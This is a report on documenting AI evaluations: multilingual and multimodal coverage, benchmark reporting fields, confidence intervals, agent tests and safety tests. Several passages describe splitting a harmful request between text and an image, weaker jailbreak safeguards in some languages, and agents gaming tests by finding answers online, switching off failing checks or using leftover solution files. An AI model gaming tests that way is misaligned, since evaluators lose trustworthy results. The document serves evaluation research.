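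A developer that releases new versions quickly may describe each one by reference to the last. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for more about known limitations, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the 3.6 Flash card, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the 3.5 Flash card. The four cards are dated from 19 May to 2 September 2026. The sentence about acceptable usage in the 3.8 card still names 3.7 Flash. Such references do little harm for a licence or a list of prohibited uses, but they are risky for a test result, because a reader three cards back can no longer be sure which model produced the number.

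### Modalities

A *modality* is a form of input or output, such as text, images, sound or video. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and text as the only output. A hospital can't tell from this list of accepted inputs whether the model can read a photographed referral letter, because a tester may have typed out every question.

Dhar and colleagues include a modality field in the EvalCard because, when a model accepts images and text, readers need to know whether a result involved both or text alone. But their template has one such field for the whole card, so it doesn't show which modalities a particular score covers. The developer should state the input and output modalities beside each test instead.

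The names of the modalities also leave a lot open:

- **Images.** Did the model see the picture, or read a description of it?
- **Audio.** Did it hear the recording, or read a transcript that other software had made? Did it reply in speech or in text?
- **Video.** How many frames did it get, and did it get the sound? NVIDIA's *gemma-4-31b-it* explains that this model processes video as a sequence of frames. Google supports audio input only on three other sizes of Gemma 4, so a video score for the 31B size covers the pictures and not the soundtrack.
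- **Computer use.** Here the model operates software by clicking and typing. Did it work from screenshots, or from the text and code behind the page? Which programs could it open, and could it send or delete anything?

Sometimes a modality belongs to a separate model with a similar name. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists separate cards for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Audio, and an earlier card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Someone who finds a speech result for "Gemini 3.8" should check which card it came from.

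A developer can measure how much the input format affects a model's score by giving the model the same questions in two formats. Suppose it scores 84% on the 1,200 medical questions as typed text and 76% on photographs of the printed pages. Both runs require the same medical knowledge, so most of the eight-point drop must come from difficulty reading the page. Comparing a text benchmark with a different image benchmark would not support that conclusion, because the image questions might be harder.

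The Frontier Model Forum warns that protection is uneven across modalities and that attackers can split a request between them, for example by putting the reasoning in text and the trigger in an image. A high refusal rate on typed requests therefore doesn't show how often a model refuses requests that use other modalities. The Forum suggests that safety tests include items such as a photograph of laboratory notes or a diagram of a computer network.

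### Languages

Developers tend to conflate the languages in the training data, the languages they claim the model supports, and the languages in which somebody tested it. Only the tested languages belong in the results, but the claimed languages are worth printing beside them because buyers need to see the gap between the two. That gap can be large. Google claims that Gemma 4 supports over 140 languages, while most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

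Ordinary language names make poor labels because testers may use different names for the same language, such as Farsi and Persian, and "Chinese" may mean Mandarin or Cantonese. Dhar and colleagues suggest ISO 639, an international standard that gives each language a short code, such as *fa* for Persian and *sw* for Swahili. Where the script or region matters, the developer can add it. For example, *zh-Hans* is Chinese in simplified characters, *zh-Hant* is Chinese in traditional characters, and *yue-Hant-HK* is Cantonese in traditional characters as written in Hong Kong. A clinic in Lisbon would want to see *pt-PT*, since a test in Brazilian Portuguese (*pt-BR*) is close to what it needs but not the same.

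The record should also state where the test items came from. Translation from English can make the phrasing stilted or change a question's meaning, and a translated safety test omits any harm that has no English counterpart. The Frontier Model Forum therefore prefers items that native speakers write from scratch with help from subject experts. Such people are scarce, so most developers will keep using translations. Those developers should state the source language, whether a person or a machine translated the items, and who checked them.

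Separate results by language matter most for safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply when someone translates it, mixes two languages in one sentence or spells it out in another alphabet. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Zhang, Patel, Truong and colleagues (2026), examined 1.9 million responses in 10 languages from 61 model configurations. The study considered whether safeguards are weaker because the models are less able in some languages, the translations are faulty or the concepts do not carry over. Faulty translation correlated only weakly with the safety gap between languages, and the study concludes that the gap has several connected causes. Better translation alone is therefore unlikely to close it.

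One of their caveats is that the prompts in their dataset, MultiJail, were originally in English, so they may work better as attacks in English than in translation. If so, the test would make the other languages look safer than they are. The same problem could affect any translated safety test.

### Three releases from 2024 and 2025

Dhar and colleagues filled in three EvalCards from published documents. The cards are now out of date, but they show how much a reader can recover when nobody has kept the three lists separate.

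Dhar and colleagues produced their most complete card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct. The model's name gives the release (November 2024), the size (7 billion parameters) and the variant. For the rest, they combined a technical report, a model card and the repository of evaluation code. The finished card lists text as the only input and output, English as the only language, nine capability scores and one safety average. The results were spread across several tables in the paper and its appendix. The researchers found no risk assessment and no procedure for disputing a result. The language entry, "1: English", is still a good one because it has no downside for the developer and lets readers see whether their language is covered.

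Qwen3-4B-Base, which the Chinese company Alibaba released on 29 April 2025, was harder. The release blog gave 119 languages as the model's training coverage without clearly identifying which of them anyone had tested. Dhar and colleagues therefore looked up the languages in each benchmark that the blog cited, and recovered 63. (Their card has 65 labels, because Chinese appears with no script, in simplified characters and in traditional ones.)

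The evidence supports a claim of testing in at most 63 of the 119 languages, or about 53%. That figure assumes that Alibaba ran every language version of every benchmark and that all 63 languages are among the 119. Coverage per test is lower, because a language counts towards the 63 if it appears in just one benchmark, even one that contains only mathematics. The card lists eleven capability tests, so running every test in every language would take 11 × 119 = 1,309 combinations. If one test covered all 63 languages and the other ten were in English only, Alibaba would have run 73 of these, or under 6%. The true distribution is unknown because the card doesn't give the languages used in any of the eleven tests.

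The blog also described abilities such as creative writing and role-playing without clearly connecting them to a test, and reported many scores without a metric or prompting method. Dhar and colleagues found no safety evaluation and no outside evaluator.

The card's label may also be wrong. It names the base model, but the card includes a score of 81.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and a rating from the competitive programming site Codeforces. A base model hasn't yet had the training that would make such results likely. The figures probably belong to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. If so, the card lists them under the wrong variant, even though specialists designed it to prevent this kind of confusion.

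The third model was Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, from December 2024. Google's documentation listed the languages that it had "trained" the model "to work on", but this does not show whether anyone measured how well the model worked in them. The EvalCard therefore has "N.A." for both the number and the names of the languages. Yet one of its rows is an audio test, CoVoST2, with "21 Lang" in brackets, so at least one evaluation covered many languages. The form had no place to record that beside the score.

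The card also covers modalities unevenly. It lists text, image, video and audio as inputs, but nine of its thirteen scores come from text tests of knowledge, code, mathematics, reasoning and long documents. Two scores are for images and one is for audio. A buyer who wants the model to interpret video has only one score to go on, 71.5 on EgoSchema.

Google's blog post mentioned a review by its Responsibility and Safety Committee but gave no findings, procedures or benchmarks. Users could take complaints to a developer forum, but Dhar and colleagues found no structured way to dispute a published score.

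### Joint testing in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes what proper testing by language involves. Safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part under the International Network. They tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

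The full set had 699 prompts from three existing datasets. People and machines translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, and native speakers checked them. Singapore's institute then ran both models on the prompts in every language. A third model rated whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and human annotators reviewed its ratings. Where the ratings differed, the human rating was used.

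On average, 85.1% of responses from Model A were acceptable and 73.7% from Model B. Most other languages came out slightly below English, and all of them stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Those averages conceal a good deal:

- Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time.
- In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category.
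- English did worse than other languages on privacy, by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B against the best non-English result. A developer can't assume that English is the safe upper limit.

The model acting as judge was unreliable in some languages. Its verdicts differed from human verdicts in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin. The judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Some of these errors may cancel out in an average, but a developer that relies on an automated judge should still publish how often it disagrees with people in each language.

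Cantonese shows why a list of languages is not enough. Canada's institute, which handled it, translated only part of the set:

| Harm category | Prompts in the full set | Prompts in Cantonese |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | |
| Privacy | 148 | 48 |
| Intellectual property | 100 | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 | |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | |
| Total | 699 | 148 |

The Cantonese set thus left out the category in which the models did worst and kept the one in which they generally did best. If a model gave acceptable responses to 50% of the jailbreaking prompts and 90% of the rest in a given language, it would score about 76% on the full set. Without the jailbreaking prompts it would score 90% and look much safer. The organisers said that they might exclude languages with partial translations from the headline figures for this reason, but a reader who sees only "ten languages" would not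 know that some sets were incomplete.

The Canadian team's notes also show how much the label "Cantonese" leaves out. The team wrote in the Hong Kong dialect with traditional characters, and had to edit the machine translations heavily because they kept slipping into Mandarin and simplified characters. Some prompts were translated from Japanese and others from English. The team judged the responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to elicit a copyright violation with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer a violation.

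The results come from one run per language, though earlier repeat runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough. Most languages had few annotators. The models are also poorly identified. Vij and colleagues name them as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but do not disclose which is Model A. They also put both at 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but the open-weight versions of Mistral Large had 123 billion, so it is unclear which Mistral model they tested.

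### Google's cards in 2026

Google's recent model cards go further than the material Dhar and colleagues worked with. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists multimodal capabilities and multilingual performance among the areas tested, includes a column of notes beside the benchmark names, and links to a separate page on methods. But "multilingual performance" doesn't specify which languages were tested, so a reader who needs Portuguese has to check the notes or the methods page to see whether it was included.

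The current flagship is Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Kavukcuoglu then announced its general availability on 13 October, the date Google DeepMind's list gives for the model card. Because two weeks passed between announcement and release, the first thing to check in the card is whether its scores belong to the version customers got in October, followed by the input type of each benchmark and the languages in any benchmark that Google calls multilingual.

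Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a companion document, also contains safety evidence for the model. Google arranged the report's chapters on misuse and safeguards by type of risk, such as cybersecurity or harmful manipulation, and none of their headings refers to a language or a modality. Readers who want to know how well the safeguards work in Korean, or against a request inside an image, have to search the text.

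### A coverage table

A developer can spare readers that search with one small table. Here is one for the invented medical model, which accepts text, images, speech and screenshots and whose developer claims support for three languages:

| Input and output | English (en) | Portuguese, Portugal (pt-PT) | French (fr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text in, text out | Medical questions: 84% (1,200 items). Refusal test: 96% (300 items) | Refusal test: 89% (300 items, translated from English by a person) | |
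| Photographed page in, text out | Medical questions: 76% (the same 1,200 items) | | |
| Speech in, text out | | | |
| Screenshots in, clicks and typing out | | | |

An empty cell means that the developer ran no test, not that it withheld a result. Nine of the twelve cells are empty, and the clinic in Lisbon can see that the developer has not tested the model's medical knowledge in Portuguese. The French column is empty, but the developer should keep it because the developer claims that the model works in French.

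## Recording capability tests so that a score can be interpreted

Once the developer of the medical model has recorded which version it tested, and in which languages and formats, it can describe the test behind the 84% score. An evaluator makes about ten decisions to produce such a score, starting with which ability to claim and ending with how to calculate the result. The record is easiest to fill in and read if it follows the order of those decisions.

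| Field | Entry for the medical test |
|---|---|
| Capability claimed | Knowledge of medicine at the level of a licensing exam |
| Benchmark and version | Name of the benchmark, version 2.1 |
| Subset | The full test set, with no items left out |
| Items | 1,200 questions with four options each |
| Prompt | One fixed template (linked), no worked examples |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, at most 8,000 tokens per answer |
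| Attempts | One per question |
| Harness | Inspect, with its version and the exact version of the test code |
| Scoring rule | Exact match on the option letter; refusals and unreadable answers count as wrong |
| Aggregation | Right answers as a share of all 1,200 questions |

### From the claim to the items

If the developer doesn't name the capability a test measures, readers will guess. A hospital that sees "84% on a medical benchmark" may conclude that the model can advise patients, which exam questions don't test. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends documenting whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts some outcome in practice. NIST's draft on benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, takes a similar approach. According to *NIST Seeks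 Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should document whether each benchmark matches their goal or serves only as a proxy. An honest entry for the medical test would state that multiple-choice questions measure knowledge, not skills such as taking a patient's history.

The version matters because benchmark makers correct wrong answers and drop bad questions, so two scores under the same name can come from different tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that some answer keys were wrong in τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. The researchers were measuring whether agents can tell when they are likely to fail, and an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong. Almost every agent scored better on this measure when the researchers used only tasks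 with verified answers.

The record should also include the date of the test, because the correct answer to a question can change. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a benchmark that asks who the current prime minister of Canada is (*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian industry ministry). The benchmark's own release date also helps readers judge the risk of *contamination*, the presence of test items in a model's training data, which inflates the score. A model whose training ended before the questions were written can't have trained on them.

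If a tester uses only part of a benchmark, the record should list the items or give the rule for choosing them, because the choice can affect the score. NIST's *New Report* summarises the agency's February 2026 analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks. One of the three was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and its chemistry questions were particularly difficult for these models. The same model would probably score higher on the physics and biology questions alone. A label such as "hard subset" isn't enough, because the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

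The number of items should be the number behind the final score, which can be much smaller than the number in the benchmark. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. If they do this on the same questions that they later report, they fit the test to those questions, and the score overstates how the model would do on others. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests dividing the items into three sets that do not overlap:

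- two to five items for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the items for tuning
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at during tuning

On a benchmark of 500 questions, the final score would then be based on 100 to 150 of them. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of items is what matters for tuning. An evaluator that tuned anything should report how many questions it used for tuning, how many it used for the final score, and how it made the split.

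### A full path for each score

Even a careful reader can misjudge a score if one name covers several tests. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example of the statement that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH". It replaces this usual combination of model, benchmark name and score with a five-level path.

| Level | What it identifies | In the GPT-5 example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Benchmarks with a common subject or origin | MATH |
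| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks, if there is one | The collection of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models |
| Benchmark | One set of items with its scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The short version sounds like a result on the whole of MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. The full path shows that the result is accuracy on one part of MATH-500, which has only 500 problems. A reader can then see that it isn't comparable with another developer's "MATH" score, which might come from the full test set or from algebra alone. If nobody knows the prompt behind this result, a warning can also be attached to this model on this path, rather than to every score that mentions MATH.

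The example also shows why the path needs an item count beside it. A score of 0.994 could come from all of MATH-500, since 497 correct answers out of 500 give exactly that figure, or from only part of it. The path also describes only the test, so the version and reasoning setting of "GPT-5" still have to come from the model's own record.

*Evaluation Cards* applied the scheme to more than 100,000 published results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That figure reflects the combined effect of everything that can vary between two runs, from the prompt to the scoring code, and does not show how much each factor contributes. A reader needs the remaining fields to find the cause of a particular gap, but developers often leave them out.

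### Prompt, sampling and attempts

The prompt entry should contain the whole template, including any standing instructions and worked examples. The Network wants scoring to be identical across models but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. A developer that compares its model with a rival's should therefore state whether both got the same prompt, and whether it spent as much effort tuning the prompt for the rival's model.

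Researchers at Princeton University found that AI agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A developer can check for this by repeating the test with a few paraphrases of the instructions. If the medical model scores 84% with the chosen wording and between 78% and 83% with four others, the developer should report all five scores.

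*Sampling settings* control how the model picks its words. *Temperature* sets how random the choice is, and top-p and top-k limit it to the likelier candidates. The developer should also give the maximum length of a response in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the limit is too low, a model that reasons at length may reach it before giving a final answer, and the harness marks the question wrong.

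The Network notes that a model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests from different customers. Providers can also serve the same model with different context lengths or at different numerical precision, so for an open-weight model the record should name the company that served it. The Network recommends a small first run to check that the results roughly match published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the evaluator is testing a damaged copy of the model.

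For attempts, the record needs the number of tries per question and what the evaluator did with them. Take again a model with a 60% chance of getting each question right, but give it five independent tries. The same answers can produce three very different scores:

- The average over all tries is 60%.
- If a question counts as solved when most of the five tries are right, the expected score is 68%.
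- If one right answer in five is enough (*pass@5*), it is 99%.

All three can be legitimate. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run five candidate solutions and keep the one that works, but a patient who asks a question once cannot pick the best of five answers.

### Harness, scoring rule and aggregation

Reporting only that a test used Inspect does not identify the harness, because many evaluators use this open-source toolkit and each adds its own test code. The Network asks for the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code, and a version number that distinguishes redesigns of the test from minor additions and bug fixes. With both, a developer that finds an error like the one in OpenAI's HealthBench runs can tell which results it affects.

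The scoring rule has to cover unusual responses, such as refusals, as well as ordinary answers. The medical model got 1,008 of 1,200 questions right, or 84%. If it refused to answer 36 of the others and the developer excluded these instead of counting them as wrong, the score would rise to 86.6% even though the number of correct answers stayed the same.

Many tests have no answer key that software can apply, so evaluators use a second language model as judge. The record should then include the judge's name, version and instructions, along with its rate of disagreement with people, which was high for some languages in the joint testing. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested language models' home recommendations to buyers for signs of racial steering. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) warns that a company may withdraw the judge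 model, after which nobody can run the evaluation as before, and recommends planning for a replacement in advance. NFHA staff also found invented content and faulty prompt templates by reading the raw data, after the automated scoring had missed both.

*Aggregation* combines the marks for individual questions into the published score. Suppose 1,000 of the medical questions concern adults and 200 concern children, and the model gets 86% of the first group right and 74% of the second. Its score is 84% over all the questions, but 80% if the two group scores are averaged. A children's hospital would need the 74% figure, which covers only the questions about children. The Network advises evaluators to choose a statistic that fits the purpose, such as the average for typical performance or the worst case for a risk assessment.

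Readers also need a *baseline*, a score to compare the final number with, often that of human experts on the same test. Even random guessing scores 25% on average on four-option questions.

### How uncertain a single score is

A score from a limited number of questions is an estimate, and a *confidence interval* shows how precise it is. In an example from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. The interval comes from a method that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927.

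A test's *n* questions can be treated as a random draw from a huge pool of similar questions, of which the model would answer a share *p* correctly. The observed share of correct answers will usually differ a little from *p*. The typical size of that difference, the *standard error*, is √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of draws, the observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p*.

Wilson's interval contains every value of *p* that fits the observed result by this standard. For 83 out of 100, these are the values that satisfy

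(0.83 − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/100

The limits are the two values at which both sides are equal. Collecting the terms gives

1.0384p² − 1.6984p + 0.6889 = 0

with the solutions p = 0.745 and p = 0.891. So the interval runs from about 74% to 89%. It is easy to check. If the true share were 74.5%, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and 1.96 times that is 8.5 points, which just reaches 83%.

The interval extends 8.5 points below 83% but only 6.1 points above it. Many reports use a simpler formula that calculates the standard error from the observed share, which here gives 76% to 90%. The two formulas nearly agree on large tests, but the simple one can be badly wrong near 100%, so a disclosure should name the formula it used. If a model gets all of 20 questions right, for example, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's runs from about 84% to 100%.

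### Comparing two scores

Suppose a second model gets 87 of 100 questions right. Its Wilson interval runs from 79% to 92%. ISED points out that the two intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to believe the second model is better. The conclusion is right for this pair, but overlap is not a reliable test of whether two models differ.

What the reader wants to know is the uncertainty of the difference. If the two models answered separate random samples of questions, the standard error of the difference combines the two individual ones:

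√(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) ≈ 0.050

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 9.9 points, so the interval around the difference of 4 points runs from about −6 to +14. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish which model is better.

The overlap rule fails if the second model instead gets 93 right. Its interval, 86% to 97%, still overlaps with the first model's 74% to 89%, but the 10-point difference has an interval from about +1 to +19. That excludes zero, so the evidence favours the model with 93. Two intervals overlap whenever the gap between the scores is smaller than their two margins added together. The margin of the difference is always smaller than that sum, because both models are unlikely to have had extreme luck in opposite directions. Readers can safely conclude that two scores differ if their intervals don't overlap, but otherwise they still have to calculate the interval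 for the difference.

In practice both models usually answer the same questions, and this allows a sharper comparison. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. Suppose that the models again score 83% and 87%, this time on the same 500 questions:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 410 | 5 |
| First model wrong | 25 | 60 |

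Only 30 questions separate them, and the second model wins 25 of these. Write *b* for the 25 and *c* for the 5. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(30 − 0.8)/500 ≈ 0.011

The interval runs from +1.9 to +6.1 points, so the second model is better on questions like these. The formula for separate samples would have given −0.4 to +8.4, which includes zero and so would not have shown which model is better.

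Pairing helps most when the two models tend to fail on the same questions, but it can't make up for too few questions. With the same proportions on a 100-question test, the models' results would differ on only six questions, and the second model would be right on five of those. Six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

A paired comparison of two models requires knowing which questions each model got right, which can't be worked out from their overall percentages. This is the best argument for publishing item-level results. A developer that has to keep the questions secret can still publish a list of item numbers, each marked right or wrong, so that outsiders can pair the results with another model's on the same items.

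### Accuracy on the benchmark and on similar questions

The calculations so far treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool, but an evaluator might care only about the questions in the benchmark itself. NIST AI 800-3, the report behind the analysis of 22 models, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance across the larger pool of similar questions.

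The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy are often the same number, but their uncertainty differs. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 83 of 100 right, its benchmark accuracy is 83% with no uncertainty, because another run would produce the same result. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by several points, because it might have scored higher or lower on another hundred questions.

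Most models vary somewhat from run to run. Suppose that a model always gets 70 of the questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has a 65% chance on each of the remaining 20. Its expected score is again 83%. Repeating the test narrows the 95% margins as follows:

| | One run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±4.2 points | ±1.9 points |
| Generalised accuracy | ±7.4 points | ±6.3 points |

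Repeating a benchmark removes most of the random variation in the model's answers, but only adding questions reduces the variation due to the choice of questions. If a developer runs a small benchmark fifty times and publishes a narrow margin of error, that margin applies to the model's accuracy on those questions. A hospital that uses it to predict the model's accuracy on its own questions will be too confident.

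Evaluators also make the opposite mistake. According to NIST, the usual method, which divides the spread of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak. The record should state which kind of accuracy its interval describes. The medical test's interval of 82% to 86% describes generalised accuracy and assumes that the 1,200 questions are a fair sample of the kind of question the developer has in mind.

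NIST also tried a more elaborate method, the *generalised linear mixed model*. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together and often yields narrower intervals. It relies on more assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check. A developer that uses this method should disclose the assumptions, as NIST recommends.

The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, and more of the variation came from some questions being harder than others. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. That inconsistency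 is harder to guard against for a user who asks a question once, and the averages don't show it.

### Extra fields for agent tests

An *agent* is an AI system that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Its score depends on more than the model, so its record needs more fields. Here they are for an invented test in which an agent books follow-up appointments in a simulated hospital calendar:

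| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Search and edit the calendar; no internet |
| Scaffold | Name and version |
| Limits per task | 200,000 tokens, 30 minutes, $2 |
| Stopping rule | The agent reports that it has finished, or reaches a limit |
| Tasks and runs | 100 tasks, five runs each |
| Average success | 70% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 52% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 85% |
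| Serious errors | Three of 500 runs cancelled another patient's appointment |

The *scaffold* is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes it the results from its tools and manages what it can remember. Two companies can put the same model in different scaffolds and get different scores. If the record names only the model, a reader will attribute the scaffold's effect on the score to the model.

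An agent that runs out of money or time fails tasks it might otherwise have finished. UK AISI has found that larger budgets raise success rates on cybersecurity tasks. A low score under a small budget therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, and a high score may depend on a budget that is unaffordable in practice. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by the standards group The Box Commons, notes that the NIST draft covers scaffolds, stopping conditions, and limits on tokens, time and cost.

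The entry for tools also helps readers judge whether the agent solved the tasks legitimately. Agents sometimes find the answers online, switch off checks they are failing, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Smith reports that CAISI considers internet access a particularly important choice for this reason. NIST advises evaluators to close such loopholes, give the agent clear rules, and agree for each benchmark on what agents may use. It also recommends reviewing run transcripts, with the help of AI tools when there are too many to read. A disclosure should state whether anyone reviewed the transcripts, how many runs involved cheating, and how the evaluator scored those runs. Evaluators should also report when a model remarks that it seems to be in a test, because the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

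The number of times each task was run matters just as much, because a single run can't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents both succeed 70% of the time. The first always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 30, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. Over five runs, the first agent completes 70% of the tasks all five times. The second completes only about 17% of the tasks all five times, although it completes nearly every task at least once. A hospital could use the first agent for the tasks it can handle and give the rest to staff, but staff would have to check everything the second agent did.

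Princeton University therefore asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and not an optional setting. Its researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs in total. They divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: does the agent do the same thing under the same conditions?
- Robustness: does it keep working when the instructions, the data format or the infrastructure change?
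- Predictability: does its stated confidence match how often it succeeds?
- Safety: when it fails, how much harm results?

The study found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. Agents have also improved a great deal since then, so the trend may not hold for current models. The case for measuring reliability separately doesn't depend on the trend, because an average doesn't show whether a failure was a wrong date format or a cancelled operation. In the customer-service test, the researchers had a model check the transcripts against a list of rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

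For agent tests, the Network refers evaluators to an example protocol from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long skilled people need for each task and examines how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A four-hour horizon means that the agent would fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It does not mean that the agent works for four hours or can safely work alone for that long. METR has also published horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. Anyone who quotes a time horizon should give the success rate, the kind of task and the source of the human times, since a horizon for programming may not apply to hospital administration.

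### What NIST and the International Network ask evaluators to report

The NIST draft contains nine practices. The last three concern analysis and reporting, and they come closest to a list of contents for a disclosure. Princeton's comment and Smith's summary show what they involve:

- **Analysis.** Evaluators should quantify uncertainty with standard errors or confidence intervals. They should consider both the variation in a model's answers and the choice of questions, and bear in mind that prompt formats and test conditions add variation which the statistics may not capture.
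- **Sharing.** They should share details of the evaluation and consider publishing item-level results as well as averages. NIST lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.
- **Claims.** They should qualify their conclusions and not stretch a benchmark score beyond what the benchmark covers.

The Network's guidance agrees with this draft on most settings. An evaluator that follows the Network's version records the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, sampling and reasoning settings, number of trials, scoring configuration and method of aggregation. It also keeps a history of the settings it tried and rejected. The differences are mainly of scope:

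| | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | The Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | Covered, including scaffolds and budgets | Out of scope, though many of the practices apply |
| Elicitation | Covered under the name "performance optimisation" | More detailed, with the three-way split of the items |
| Interpretation | Guidance on statistical analysis and on qualified claims | Out of scope, apart from a request to report uncertainty |
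| Detailed results | Consider publishing item-level results; transcripts as an emerging practice | Keep full logs of the model's and the judge's work |

The last row matters most for a disclosure, because an evaluator can keep perfect logs, as the Network asks, and still publish only an average. The NIST draft is more useful for comparing two models by pairing their answers, while the Network's advice on tuning is more practical for an outside evaluator planning its first test. The two are compatible, so a developer can take its reporting fields from NIST and its test procedure from the Network.

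NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's guidance still cited the draft in July, and NIST seems not to have issued a final version by early December. Its newer drafts cover other kinds of test. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Network members plan further guidance, with particular attention to what agents can do. Until a final text appears, a developer that follows NIST AI 800-2 should cite it as the January 2026 draft, because the numbering and content of the practices may change.

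## Recording safety tests and the conclusions drawn from them

The record of a safety test needs every field that the record of a capability test needs, and some more, because the developer's incentives are reversed. A developer has every reason to get the best out of its model on a medical benchmark, where it wants a high score. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a low score is the favourable result, so a careless prompt, a short time limit or a few refusals can make the model look safer than it is.

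### What a safety score leaves out

Suppose the developer of the medical model also wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. It asks the model 500 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and the model gets 56% right. A reader can't judge that figure without four more facts:

- The threat model. Advice on failed experiments matters most to novices, who lack practical skill. The score shows little about whether the model could help a team of specialists design a new pathogen.
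- The state of the safeguards. If the model refused 100 questions and got 280 of the other 400 right, it scored 56% on the whole test but 70% on the questions it answered. An attacker who gets past the refusals may have the use of the 70% model.
- A baseline. A score of 56% could be better or worse than a biology student's.
- The link to a decision. Unless the developer states which score would have led to stronger safeguards or a later release, readers can't tell whether the test had any influence.

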